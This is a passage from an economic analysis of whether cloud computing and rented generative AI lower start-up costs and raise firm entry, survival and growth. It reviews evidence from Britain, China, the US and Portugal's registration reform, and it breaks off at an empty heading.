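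Fast broadband could have helped young firms in ways unrelated to the cloud. However, firms more than a kilometre from an upgraded exchange, where fibre was little faster than the old connections, showed no significant change in employment. Access to fibre also had little relation to whether firms sold online or shared data with their suppliers. Any other benefit that explained the results would have to come from fast connections, help mainly young firms and not affect the use of the other technologies that the researchers checked.

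Firms that adopted the cloud cut their investment in IT equipment per employee by 42 percent, which is direct evidence of a fixed cost turning into a variable one. However, the cut came from older firms, which were not the ones that grew. DeStefano and colleagues found no significant change in investment among young firms, perhaps because they had little equipment to replace.

Young firms were also slower to adopt the cloud. In 2013 and 2015, about a quarter of them used it, compared with just over a third of older firms, so established firms may adopt a service first even when it suits new firms in principle.

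These results can't show whether cloud computing led people to start firms. DeStefano and colleagues excluded firms founded after 2008, because later founders might have chosen a location for its broadband. Firms that closed before 2013 are also missing from the results, because firms were first asked about the cloud that year. The "young" firms were at least five years old by then and had survived the period when most failures of new firms occur.

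Research on France by Caldarola and Fontanelli (2024), cited by Jin and McElheran, also suggests that cloud technologies favour the growth of smaller firms. Small firms are not always new, but DeStefano and colleagues found that the gains in Britain were largest for firms that were both small and young.

### More entry and more exit in China

China offers better evidence on entry because its registers record the opening and closing of every company. Foreign cloud providers could not easily operate there until 2013, when the government let them in through local partners. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced services that year, several Chinese providers launched their own, and a long price war began.

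Lu and colleagues used this fall in prices to study company registrations from 2007 to 2018. For each of 89 industries, they measured exposure to cloud computing as the share of companies in 2012 whose official business description included words such as "online" or "software". They measured exposure to AI in the same way, using words such as "algorithms", "intelligence" and "automation". The table shows how outcomes changed after 2013 in an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

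| Outcome | More exposed to cloud | More exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | +13% to +25% | No significant change |
| Chance of closing, small firms | +18% | +1% |
| Chance of closing, medium firms | +14% | −5% |
| Chance of closing, large firms | +12% | −22% |
| Industry concentration, by assets | −22% to −35% | +11% to +19% |

Cloud computing brought more firms into an industry and pushed more out, especially small ones. Registrations outnumbered closures by almost three to one, so similar percentage increases in both still raised the number of firms. The average firm also became smaller. Lu and colleagues attribute the closures to competition from new firms, whose lower costs drove down prices and hurt companies still paying for their own equipment.

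Outside investors were about 50% more likely to invest in a firm in the more exposed industries, though from a very low base. The increase went to medium and large firms, with no significant change for the smallest third. So in China, cheap computing brought in many small firms but did not noticeably increase investors' interest in them.

Some of the increase in entry may have had other causes. In 2013 the Chinese government also began encouraging small firms to use cloud computing, and in 2014 it abolished minimum capital requirements for most new companies. The 2014 reform applied to nearly every industry, but it may have helped a founder with a website more than one with a factory. If so, it added to the difference that Lu and colleagues attribute to the cloud.

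The discouraging results for new firms in the AI column concern a different product from AI-as-a-service. The exposure measure dates from 2012, and most of the industries that scored high on AI and low on cloud were in manufacturing, where "automation" usually meant machines. Lu and colleagues assume that a firm using AI has to collect its own data and hire specialists, which raises its fixed costs. Their separate evidence from companies on the Chinese stock market is consistent with this assumption. A company's fixed assets rose relative to its income after it began using AI and fell after it began using the cloud.

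A firm that rents a language model by the token avoids most of those fixed costs. Its finances look more like those of the cloud users, so the cloud column is probably the better guide to the effects of rented AI, except in markets where success depends on a firm's own data.

### Same tools, similar firms?

Start-ups that all rent from the same suppliers might become more alike. Jin and McElheran mention this as a drawback of outsourcing, since a firm's competitors can rent whatever it rents. They therefore expect firms to build some systems of their own, and young plants did keep buying computers even though doing so was associated with a higher chance of closing. They also cite Impink (2022) on high-tech start-ups' strong preference for renting, which suggests that start-ups willingly give up this distinctiveness.

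It is unclear whether cloud computing harmed new firms. In the Chinese industries most exposed to the cloud, the usual measure of variation in firm size fell by 5 or 6 percent. But firms of similar size can sell very different things, and none of these studies compares what start-ups offered their customers. Renting servers also does little to make products alike. Dropbox and a travel website could use identical machines and still offer different products, because their own engineers wrote the software that customers saw.

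A rented AI model supplies part of the product. If two ventures use the same model to check the same tenancy agreement, their reports may flag the same clauses in similar words. The ventures have to work harder to stand out than two companies that shared only a data centre.

### From servers to models

AI should affect the timing of spending as cloud computing did, and renting should again be valuable when demand is hard to predict. If Jin and McElheran are right about the reason, AI services will help most in new markets, and even founders with plenty of money will benefit.

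AI start-ups may develop differently from earlier cloud-based start-ups after they succeed. Dropbox could buy the same kinds of machine that it had been renting from Amazon. A venture built on a closed model can't buy that model, so it has to keep paying by the token, move to an open model or train its own. In the American data, start-ups that had raised less at first caught up within three years. AI start-ups may catch up too, but they would spend part of the money on a supplier's bills rather than on equipment that lowers their costs.

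Renting an AI model can also replace more of a new firm's budget than cloud computing did. Cloud computing mainly replaced servers, which are only a fifth of the tenancy checker's hypothetical upfront cost, while renting a model also removes most of the rest. On that reasoning, first funding rounds should have shrunk much more after 2022 than they did after 2006. The median American seed round was still at least $3 million in 2026, though higher valuations may be hiding part of the saving.

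The history of the cloud is also a reason not to judge AI too early. Gains at young American plants didn't appear until three years after Amazon launched its cloud service, and most British firms still weren't using the cloud in 2015. AI has spread faster, but firms may need just as long to reorganise their work around it.

Researchers will also find the effects of AI harder to measure than those of cloud computing. Ewens and colleagues could compare travel websites with drug companies because cloud computing barely affected drug companies. But a drug company can use a language model to search the literature, and a plumber can use one to write quotes. Almost every industry can now use AI, so economists can compare only firms that it helps more with firms that it helps less. If AI leads more people to start firms in both groups, that comparison will miss part of the increase.

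## Whether generative AI has increased venture formation

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above half a million. A business application is a request for an employer identification number, which a US firm needs to pay staff and often to open a bank account. The average in 2018 and 2019 was 292,344 a month, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). Duprey calls AI the most likely reason the country is gaining business owners faster than employers.

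ChatGPT can't explain the first two-thirds of the rise in business applications. Applications have averaged 495,666 a month since January 2025, about 203,000 more than before the pandemic. But they had already reached about 424,000 a month in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year.

### From applications to employers

Only 34,131 of October's applicants, or 6.8 percent, gave a date on which they planned to start paying wages. The US Census Bureau also publishes a broader count of "high-propensity" applications, which come from the kinds of businesses that often end up with a payroll, such as corporations, businesses that plan to hire, and restaurants. A third measure, business formations, counts the applicants that owe payroll tax within four quarters of applying.

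Payroll records arrive late, so actual formations are known only for applications filed up to December 2023. The Census Bureau uses a statistical model to project formations from later applications. Its *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) explains that each projection estimates how many of one month's applicants will later start firms, not how many firms opened that month. The projection for October's applicants was 27,867. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that this projection was 1.8 percent lower than September's, while applications fell by 6.0 percent.

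The table gives monthly averages from *Business Applications* (2026), *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026) and *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026), all from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 2026 figure for all applications is approximate because it combines FRED's total for 2025 with Duprey's average.

| Year of application | All applications | High-propensity | Employers within four quarters |
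|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 26,400 |
| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 24,800 |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 24,300 |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 24,100 (projected) |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 24,600 (projected) |
| 2026, to October | 528,000 | 147,000 | 28,200 (projected) |

Between 2022 and 2026, all business applications rose by about 25 percent, but high-propensity applications rose by only 3 percent. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, Americans filed 7.8 percent more applications than in 2022, but the number that led to a business with employees within four quarters fell by 2.1 percent, according to FRED's *Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026).

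The projections for 2026 are more encouraging, at 14 percent above the 2022 figure. But the model bases its prediction for each application on what similar applicants did in the past. If founders now use AI to put off their first hire, the model will predict too many employers. The Bureau first projected 28,994 formations from February's applications and has since cut that to 27,829. On its current timetable, the Bureau won't know how many of 2026's applicants became employers until late 2029.

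Applying is free and takes a few minutes online, so the number of business applications reflects many things besides serious plans to start a firm. In February 2026, retail applications fell by almost 30 percent from the previous month, enough to account for the entire fall in the national total. The industries where AI should matter most are also too small to change that total much. The information sector, which includes software publishing and media, made up about 2 percent of applications in the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026*, so doubling its applications would raise the total by about 2 percent.

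Application counts include many businesses that will never exist, while employer formations leave out the one-person firms that AI is most likely to have made possible. A founder who uses AI instead of hiring an assistant may run a profitable business for years without owing payroll tax. The flat trend in high-propensity applications is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

The definition of a high-propensity application has also changed. In December 2025, the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) reported 179,378 such applications for November. The figure for that month is now 143,355. Routine revisions account for some of the difference, but since January 2026 the Bureau has also excluded applications linked to internet sales, according to a notice on its *Business Formation Statistics* page. It made the change after reviewing which kinds of application tend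 to produce employers.

### Industries that use AI more

National totals can't show what would have happened without AI, so Bena and colleagues compare industries. Their measure of exposure starts from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the Claude model by the work task involved. They took the share of use in December 2024 that went to each of about 19,000 tasks, combined the tasks into 923 occupations, and weighted the occupations by their share of each industry's jobs:

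industry's exposure = sum of (occupation's share of jobs × occupation's exposure)

If 30 percent of an industry's workers are in an occupation with an exposure of 0.20 and the rest are in occupations with no exposure, the industry's exposure is 0.06. Software ranks near the top, while mining and delivery services rank near the bottom.

The study then uses difference-in-differences to compare the change in industries above the median exposure with the change in those below it. More than half of the narrowly defined industries appear to have no exposure, so the study is roughly comparing industries that have some use for AI with those that have none.

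| Outcome in more exposed industries | Data | Change relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Census filings | +3.8% |
| Applications from corporations | Census filings | +5.5% |
| Number of new firms | Data Axle, a commercial directory | over +20% |
| Employees per start-up at the end of its first calendar year | Crunchbase and LinkedIn | about −25% |
| Employment in firms under two years old | Census workforce data | +7.4% |
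| Average earnings in those firms | Census workforce data | about +5% |
| Employment in older firms | Census workforce data | no significant change |

The average start-up in the Crunchbase sample had 4.6 employees, so a reduction of a quarter is about one person. All the extra entry came from firms that started smaller than is usual for their industry. Start-ups also employed people in fewer occupations, and software developers rose from 6.6 to 11.3 percent of their staff.

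Bena and colleagues conclude that the extra firms more than make up for their smaller size, but by their own figures, 20 percent more firms with 25 percent fewer employees each would reduce employment by 10 percent. For employment to rise by 7.4 percent with 20 percent more firms, average size can have fallen by only about 10 percent. Both estimates of the fall in size can be right, because Crunchbase lists mostly technology start-ups, whereas the workforce data cover new employers of every kind. So the 25 percent reduction probably doesn't apply to new firms in general.

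New firms in exposed industries also spread to more places, and their concentration by county fell by over 16 percent relative to other industries. Some of that fall follows automatically from having more new firms. An industry with one new firm has all its entry in one county, and a second firm elsewhere halves its measured concentration even if founders' preferences haven't changed. The more convincing evidence is that entry grew more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main centres of venture capital, and more in counties where few people already worked in the industry. Founders there had the fewest investors and specialists nearby, so a service that replaces some of both should help them most.

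The exposure measure may be circular because it relies on conversations from two years after ChatGPT's release. If an industry happened to gain many start-ups in 2023 and their founders used Claude, the start-ups would make its tasks look more exposed. This probably matters little, because the ranking of industries is similar to rankings that other researchers made by judging which tasks AI could do, and the results are similar with data from Microsoft's Copilot.

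### Neighbourhoods in China

Cai and colleagues compare places instead of industries in their study of Chinese company registrations. They divided the country into 166,156 map cells of about five square kilometres each and marked the 10,183 where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They expected people who already understood AI to be quicker to use it, so the effect of ChatGPT should show up near them first. Comparing cells within the same city and quarter removes the influence of anything that affected the whole city.

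After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. Multiplying that by the number of such cells gives about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new firms in China. The increase came entirely from firms with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), and the number of larger new firms fell.

The 6.0 percent estimate rests on the assumption that AI had no effect in cells without patents. The true figure is higher if AI helped founders everywhere, and lower if founders who would have registered a few streets away chose an address in a technology park, because those firms would have existed anyway.

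Several checks support the result. It largely disappears when Cai and colleagues mark cells by patents unrelated to AI, and it remains when they exclude Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. But in January 2026 comments on the paper, the MIT economist Hui Chen suggested that AI patents might simply mark centres of innovation. Only 6 percent of cells had an AI patent, and Chen recommended that the test with other patents mark an equally small share.

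The fall in larger firms is harder to interpret because registered capital is what owners promise to put in, not what they spend. Using rough averages for all cells, Chen estimated that small new firms rose from 1.5 to 3.2 per cell per quarter after ChatGPT, while larger ones fell from 2.75 to 1.4. The total therefore rose only from 4.25 to 4.6. Chen asked whether AI was replacing ambitious start-ups with marginal ones.

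A change in the law is another possible explanation. In December 2023 China passed a revised company law, in force from July 2024, that gives owners of most new companies five years to pay in the capital they promise. Previously there was generally no deadline, so promising a large sum cost them nothing. Many founders who would once have promised 2 million yuan probably now promise 500,000, which moves their firms from the "large" group to the "small" one even though the firms are no different. If business districts have both more AI patents and more registrations, this switch would also be bigger in the cells with patents. But it would not explain why the total number of firms rose more in those cells.

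The effect was stronger among firms that needed less financing. AI seems to have helped most with businesses that were already fairly cheap to start, where the founder may have lacked skills or time rather than capital. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years also fell, which fits this explanation. If AI mainly saved founders money, expensive businesses might be expected to benefit most, but they often need machinery or premises, which AI can't supply.

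### Two projects from Chicago

A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), measures how much AI helps with the work of starting a firm, rather than with an industry's everyday tasks. It uses language models to derive a score from entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies, and checks the score against a survey of 582 new US entrepreneurs. Industries with higher scores had over 10 percent more firm formation after ChatGPT's release.

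The dissertation also tests three explanations for the increase. It finds no evidence that capital moved towards the affected industries or that AI filled gaps in founders' skills. The increase came in industries where AI can help and founders need to experiment, which suggests that cheaper testing caused it. Of the results on entry, this one is closest to the calculation for the $60,000 test, in which founders gain mainly by learning early whether anyone will buy.

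Bena and colleagues cite *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, a 2026 working paper by Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang. An undated project page with the same title at Chicago's business school seems to describe an earlier stage of the research. Both apply difference-in-differences to US industries around ChatGPT's release, and both concern the cost of experiments. But the page measures how well AI complements an industry's ordinary tasks, and its data stop in the third quarter of 2023. It reports a significant increase in new firms, without giving the size, and no change in the number of firms that closed.

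The two are best treated as one line of research whose methods changed, because counting them as separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

### New products or cheaper starts?

Generative AI made many businesses cheaper to start, and it also gave founders new products to sell. Companies that generate videos from written descriptions, for example, rely on the technology for their product, and founders might have started just as many of them even if doing so had been expensive. Industries exposed to generative AI, such as software, gained both the new products and the savings.

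Bena and colleagues distinguish AI-native start-ups, whose products depend on generative AI, from AI-enabled start-ups, which use it in their own operations. A firm can be both. They classified start-ups listed on Crunchbase using automated searches of websites, blogs, job advertisements and interviews. Among the firms they could classify, 42.8 percent of those founded in 2023 or later were AI-native. Verified internal use was less common, at 13 percent of start-ups of all ages with enough information to search. That figure is probably too low, because companies publicize their products more than the software they use internally.

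These shares can't show how many additional firms came from new products and how many from cheaper starts. Suppose exposed industries would have had 100 new firms without generative AI and had 120 with it. If 43 percent of the 120 are AI-native, that is about 51 firms, which is more than the whole increase. All 20 extra firms might have come from new products. But if the founders of 40 of the 51 would have started ordinary software companies anyway, new products might account for only 11 of the extra firms and cheaper starts for the other nine.

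The share of start-ups that are AI-enabled also doesn't show whether generative AI has increased venture formation. It rose sharply after 2022, especially in exposed industries, but it would have done so even if the same people had founded the same firms and then started using ChatGPT.

Renting models also makes the distinction less clear. About 44 percent of the AI-native start-ups depend heavily on other companies' models, another 51 percent use them to a meaningful extent, and only 1.3 percent build core models or infrastructure. The tenancy checker is an AI product, but its founders can offer it for $60,000 only because they don't have to train the model. Cheap access helped create the opportunity for a venture like theirs.

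A cleaner test would use firms selling things that people already sold before 2022. The Chinese results come closest, since much of the extra entry was in retail and business services, though an online platform may well sell something new. At the other extreme, *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, most of them software, for others to vote on. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of founders working alone, but teams still took most of the top places. A launch proves that a product exists, which a tax form does not, but it doesn't prove that there is a company behind the product. The site also caters to technology enthusiasts, so it was bound to fill up with AI products.

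### What else changed after 2022

A difference-in-differences study removes the effects of anything that affected all industries equally. Its estimate can still be biased by other events that affected industries exposed to generative AI differently from the rest at about the time the technology became available.

Remote work could explain why entry rose more in industries exposed to AI, because the jobs people can do from home, such as programming and marketing, are largely the jobs that AI can assist. It could also explain why founders spread out from the usual centres. But it would have to have affected entry with a delay of two years or more, because remote work took off in 2020 and Bena and colleagues found no sign that exposed industries were pulling ahead before late 2022. Such a delay is possible if people moved to cheaper towns first and started firms later, perhaps when their employers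 called them back to the office.

Interest rates fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Expensive borrowing hurts a builder, who needs trucks, more than a consultant, who needs a laptop. If entry stayed at 100 firms in exposed industries and fell from 100 to 83 in the others, the method would produce an estimate of a 20 percent increase even though nobody had started an extra firm. But higher rates also reduced the supply of venture capital, which should have hurt software start-ups most, so the overall bias could be in either direction.

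Tax law probably discouraged new firms in exposed industries such as software at first, so the studies may understate AI's effect. From 2022, US companies had to spread the cost of developing software at home over five years instead of deducting it at once. A new company with $500,000 of revenue that spent it all on developers could deduct only $50,000 in the first year and might owe $94,500 in tax despite making no profit. Congress restored the full deduction in July 2025, too late to affect the comparisons by Bena and colleagues, but the change may have contributed to the rise in applications since.

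Bena and colleagues directly test only one rival explanation of this kind, that exposed industries were recovering from the pandemic. They grouped industries by how many of their firms had closed in 2020 and 2021 and allowed each group its own trend. The estimates hardly changed, and they grew slightly when the researchers left out 2020.

The effect also appeared quickly, reaching statistical significance in the application data by the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and OpenAI had barely begun to sell API access to the model behind it. People can apply for a tax number within days of having an idea, so an early rise in applications is plausible. But the rise can't have come from working products built on that model, and it may partly reflect excitement. The effect then grew as the tools improved, which is easier to attribute to AI than a single jump would be.

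In China, the effect of generative AI is harder to isolate because the government abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Small shops and service firms in busy districts had the most to gain from reopening. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the authorities did not clear the first Chinese chatbots for general release until August 2023. But reopening should also have helped busy districts whose patents were unrelated to AI, and Cai and colleagues found little effect in those districts.

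### Pulled in or pushed out

Economists distinguish opportunity entry, when people start firms because they see an opportunity, from necessity entry, when they have no better way to earn a living. If AI led an employer to dismiss a copywriter, who then registered as a freelancer, AI would have increased the number of ventures without making ventures cheaper to start. Layoffs unrelated to AI could also increase the number of ventures, and many technology firms were cutting staff in late 2022 and 2023.

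Bena and colleagues find little sign that worsening job prospects pushed founders into starting firms. After 2022, founders in industries exposed to generative AI came more often from employers in the fastest-growing tenth, but no more often from those in the fastest-shrinking tenth. Their previous pay had not fallen relative to that of other founders, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut to start their firms. They had held fewer management jobs and had somewhat less formal education, but just as much work experience. When describing themselves, they mentioned raising capital less and AI skills more.

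This is good evidence about founders of technology start-ups, but it leaves out the people most likely to have been pushed into working for themselves by losing a job. The researchers could match LinkedIn profiles for the founders of only about a third of the Crunchbase start-ups, and a dismissed copywriter looking for clients is unlikely to be on Crunchbase. The measure also describes the employer, so it misses people who lost their jobs at companies that were growing overall.

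Other results are more compatible with people starting businesses out of necessity. Marchesi and Tang found that workers in occupations compatible with AI became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT's release, which could reflect either opportunity or necessity. Gupta and colleagues found that workers who left AI-exposed start-ups spent longer unemployed and moved to lower-paid jobs, and people in that position have more reason than most to work for themselves. Bena and colleagues also cite research by Bao and colleagues (2025) on the technology sector, where AI may have pushed displaced workers into starting firms.

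Some founders fit neither description. Duprey points out that unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October 2026, while an index of consumer confidence stood at 48.0, a level usually seen in recessions. People who have jobs but worry about losing them may be starting cheap side businesses for a second income. AI would then encourage them in two ways, by making a side business cheaper and perhaps by causing some of the worry.

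### Does anyone observe the spending?

The claim that AI-as-a-service leads more people to start firms by turning fixed costs into variable ones is about founders' budgets, which none of these studies measures. Bena and colleagues infer AI use from an industry's mix of jobs and, for some start-ups, from what the companies say online. Cai and colleagues infer it from old patents in the surrounding area. The Chicago dissertation uses a score taken from handbooks. The closest measure of upfront capital is registered capital in China, which is the amount owners pledge to contribute.

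The available data on AI spending leave out people who never tried to start a firm. Ramp's payment records, which other researchers used to track the decline in freelance work, begin only once a firm is operating. In OpenAI's data, people already running a business made up 67 percent of entrepreneurial users on ChatGPT's free plan, 78 percent on the paid Plus plan and 81 percent on the more expensive Pro plan. The rest were still planning or exploring. This suggests that founders spend little on AI until they have customers, as one would expect of a variable cost, but the figures do not show what founders would have spent without AI.

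Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could give free API credits and a little training to a random selection of people who are thinking about starting a business, then record who in the whole group opens one and what everyone spends before the first sale. The experiment with 515 start-ups used a similar method, but its participants had already started their businesses, and all of them were given access to AI.

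### Why the estimates differ

The percentages look comparable, but each has a different meaning.

| Study | What it counts | What the percentage compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | US applications for tax numbers | Broad sectors above and below median exposure | 3.8% |
| Bena and colleagues | US firms in a commercial directory | Narrow industries above and below median exposure | over 20% |
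| *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* | US firm formation | Industries more and less compatible with AI | over 10% |
| Cai and colleagues | Chinese company registrations | Extra firms near AI patents, as a share of all new firms | 6.0% |

Gupta and colleagues also report an increase in new US firms, which they link to venture capital moving towards smaller and more frequent investments.

The 3.8 and 20 percent figures are far apart even though both come from the same paper and the same country. One possible reason is that most applications never become businesses. If a fifth of applicants are serious and their number rises by 20 percent, total applications rise by only 4 percent. But high-propensity applications also rose by 3.8 percent, and they should have risen by more if this were the main reason.

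Industry definitions probably matter too. The Census data have only about 20 broad sectors, which group software publishers with cinemas and radio stations. This mixing shrinks the difference between exposed and unexposed groups, and with so few sectors, a single unusual sector can change the result.

The narrower comparison appears to give every industry the same weight, so its 20 percent figure is a poor guide to how many extra firms the country has. If one exposed industry goes from five new firms a year to six while another stays at 5,000, the average increase is 10 percent, but the total number of new firms rises by only 0.02 percent. Some kinds of new firm may also appear in commercial directories sooner than others, because an online company with a website is easier to find than a local gardener.

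The American figures measure how much entry rose in exposed industries relative to other industries, not how much it rose nationally. Suppose exposed industries produce 40 percent of new firms, and entry there rises by 20 percent relative to the rest. If AI has no effect elsewhere, the country gets 8 percent more new firms. If AI also raises entry in the other industries by 5 percent, the national increase is about 13 percent, though the relative difference is still 20 percent. If AI has no effect anywhere but higher interest rates cut entry in the other industries, the relative difference could also be 20 percent, even though the country has fewer new firms than before.

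## Whether cheaper starts lead to survival and growth

Lower costs may help a firm last longer once it is open, but starting a company for $60,000 instead of $600,000 doesn't make anyone better at running it. Lower costs also attract people who would otherwise have stayed in their jobs, some of them with weaker ideas. So even if generative AI has led to more new firms, the share that survive could go up or down.

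### Longer runways and thinner profits

Low fixed costs make a firm's savings last longer. Suppose two tenancy-checking ventures each sell 1,000 checks a month at $10 and have $110,000 in the bank. One runs its own system. It keeps $9 from each check and pays $20,000 a month for staff and servers, so it loses $11,000 a month and runs out of money in ten months. The other rents a model. It keeps $6 from each check but has fixed costs of $8,000 a month, so it loses $2,000 a month and lasts more than four years.

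The renting venture would count as a success in a three-year survival rate, although it has never made a profit. Its founders may use the time to reach break-even, since they need only about 330 more sales a month, while the other venture needs more than 1,200. But they may also spend four years on a business they should have left after six months.

Competition makes survival harder because rivals can start just as cheaply. In the earlier example of free entry, each of the six renting firms earned only about $13,000 after its fixed cost. A firm with so little profit may not survive one bad year. The evidence from cloud computing is mixed. Young American factories that rented more computing closed slightly less often, but closures rose in the Chinese industries where cheap computing brought in the most new firms.

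### Who enters when starting is cheap

Branstetter, Lima and colleagues (2014), in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, use a two-year model to show how cheaper entry can lower the average survival rate. In the model, everyone could earn the same wage in a job, but some people are better at business. A founder pays F to open, and only then learns how far her yearly profit will differ from what she expected. The difference is equally likely to be anywhere between −u and +u. After the first year she closes if a job would pay more.

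Let x be how much more she expects to earn each year from the business than from a job, before paying F. She should start if

x + (x + u)² / 4u ≥ F

The first term is her expected gain in the first year. The second is what she can expect from the second year, when she will continue only if the business is going well. Her chance of continuing is

1/2 + x / 2u

The entry cost F affects whether a founder starts, but it does not appear in the formula for survival. In this model, cheaper entry therefore leaves each founder's chance of survival unchanged and lowers the average only by bringing in founders with a smaller x.

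Suppose u is $1 million. If starting costs $600,000, the least promising founder who goes ahead expects to earn about $225,000 a year more than in a job, and she has a 61 percent chance of continuing. If starting costs $60,000, the least promising founder who goes ahead expects to earn about $130,000 a year less than in a job, and her chance of continuing is 44 percent. Trying is still worthwhile for her because she can go back to work after a bad year and carry on after a good one.

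In the model, anyone can raise the money to start. In reality, a $600,000 starting cost also keeps out people with excellent ideas but small savings, like the able but poor young men in Evans and Jovanovic's study. If many of those who enter when costs fall are like them, average survival could rise.

### When closing early is a good result

Early closures can also mean founders are using cheap tests well. The table shows outcomes for 100 ventures like the tenancy checker, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The test costs $60,000 and wrongly passes 20 percent of the ideas that will fail.

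| | Build everything at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Close after the test | 0 | 72 |
| Fail after spending $600,000 | 90 | 18 |
| Succeed | 10 | 10 |
| Money spent on failures | $54.0 million | $15.1 million |

Ninety ventures fail with or without testing, but testing cuts the money spent on them by almost three-quarters. Seventy-two of those that test first could close within months, whereas ventures that build everything at once might take two years to fail. Testing would therefore look harmful to anyone who measured only first-year survival.

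The survival rate also depends on when founders register their firms. If all 100 register before the test, 10 percent of the registered firms eventually succeed. If founders register only after passing, there are just 28 registered firms, and 36 percent of them succeed. AI could therefore seem to improve or worsen founders' chances just by changing when they register.

### Portugal's one-hour registration

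Portugal made it much cheaper to start a company by simplifying registration, with no new technology involved. Before 2005, founders had to visit several public agencies, complete 20 forms, wait 54 to 78 days and pay almost €2,000. The government then began opening one-stop shops where they could register a company in an hour for €360. The reform did little for a company after it opened, so it is a fairly clean test of what happens when cheaper entry changes who starts a firm.

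The first shops opened in four counties in July 2005. By the end of 2009 there were 162 shops in 144 of the country's 308 counties. Because the shops opened at different times, Branstetter and colleagues could compare the number of new firms in each county shortly before and after its shop opened. They used government records of nearly all private firms with at least one employee.

The number of new firms rose by about 17 percent, and the number of jobs in them by about 22 percent. Entry had not been rising unusually in the months before the shops opened, so it is less likely that the government had chosen places where business was already picking up.

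Most of the extra firms were small. The increase was clear among firms that started with two to five employees, but not among larger ones. The increase came from farming, construction and shops, with no significant change in high-technology industries. The founders the reform drew in were older and less educated than usual, and more of them were women.

About 83 percent of firms founded in the year before a shop opened survived at least two years. In the main estimate, the reform reduced two-year survival by about four percentage points, and a second method gave a drop of about three. The drop was similar after Branstetter and colleagues controlled for founders' age, sex, education and experience, so changes in those characteristics do not fully explain it.

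The figures also allow a rough estimate of how the extra firms fared. Suppose a county used to have 100 new firms, of which 83 survived for two years. After the reform it has 117, of which 79 percent, or about 92, survive. If the original 100 did as well as before, about nine of the 17 extra firms lasted two years, though their true survival rate could be anywhere from under 30 to over 80 percent. The total number of survivors rose by about 11 percent even though the survival rate fell.

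It is less clear whether the extra firms grew. New firms' initial sales per employee were about 9 percent lower after the reform according to one method, but the other showed no clear change. Estimates of the effect on jobs one and two years after opening were too imprecise to be useful. Branstetter and colleagues calculate that shops in every county would have added about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs over two years, in a labour force of 5.5 million.

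Founders who would not have started a business if it took €1,600 and a two-month wait are probably very different from founders who needed $600,000 to build software. The software founders may be highly capable and lack only money. Portugal's results are therefore a better guide to AI's effect on shops and small service businesses than to its effect on software companies.

### How existing start-ups fared after ChatGPT

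AI can keep helping a firm after it opens, unlike a registration office. Gupta and colleagues studied this in 94,789 US start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimated what share of each start-up's work generative AI could do, based on its staff's occupations just before ChatGPT's release. They then compared start-ups with higher and lower shares up to August 2025, allowing for trends in each industry and state.

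The main results describe a "fully exposed" start-up, in which AI could do all the work. The median start-up has an exposure of only about 40 percent, and nine in ten are at 50 percent or below. The last column of the table scales the results to the median.

| Change compared with a start-up with no exposure | Fully exposed | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −8% | −3% |
| Code contributions on GitHub | +64% | +22% |
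| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales | +25% | +10% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | +20% | +8% |
| Chance of a venture capital round | +21% | +8% |
| Chance of a late-stage round | +59% | +24% |
| Total money raised | +50% | +18% |

The paper's introduction describes the sales measure as the top quarter, but the results are for the top fifth. About 18 percent of the start-ups with sales data were in that group before ChatGPT, so the gain for the median start-up is less than two percentage points.

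The job losses fell mostly on junior staff and people who carried out tasks rather than managed them. Start-ups whose founders had computer science degrees cut staff by about 19 percent at full exposure, compared with 5 percent for the others. Founders who had started a company before did not cut noticeably more or less than first-time founders. Technical skill seems to have mattered more than business experience for how far a start-up reorganised around AI, at least in these early years.

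The evidence on output is weaker than the evidence on staff. Only a fifth of the start-ups had records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and the 64 percent rise is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Engineers who use AI may also submit more code without making a better product. The sales figures cover fewer than half of the start-ups and come from a commercial directory, and such directories often estimate private companies' sales. The funding results cover more companies, but investors were keen on anything connected with AI, so a new funding round does not prove that a start-up had become more efficient.

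Gupta and colleagues do not report how many of the start-ups closed. The sample includes only start-ups that had staff in the autumn of 2022, so it leaves out those that had already failed. Every company has 16 quarterly records, so a start-up that closed later seems to stay in the sample with no employees. Some of the 8 percent fall in employment could therefore come from closures rather than from surviving start-ups employing fewer people.

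All these founders had also started their companies before ChatGPT existed, when starting was more expensive. The results suggest that AI helped companies that had already been founded despite the higher cost. Companies founded later because AI made starting cheaper may do worse, as the extra Portuguese firms did.

### Start-ups founded after ChatGPT

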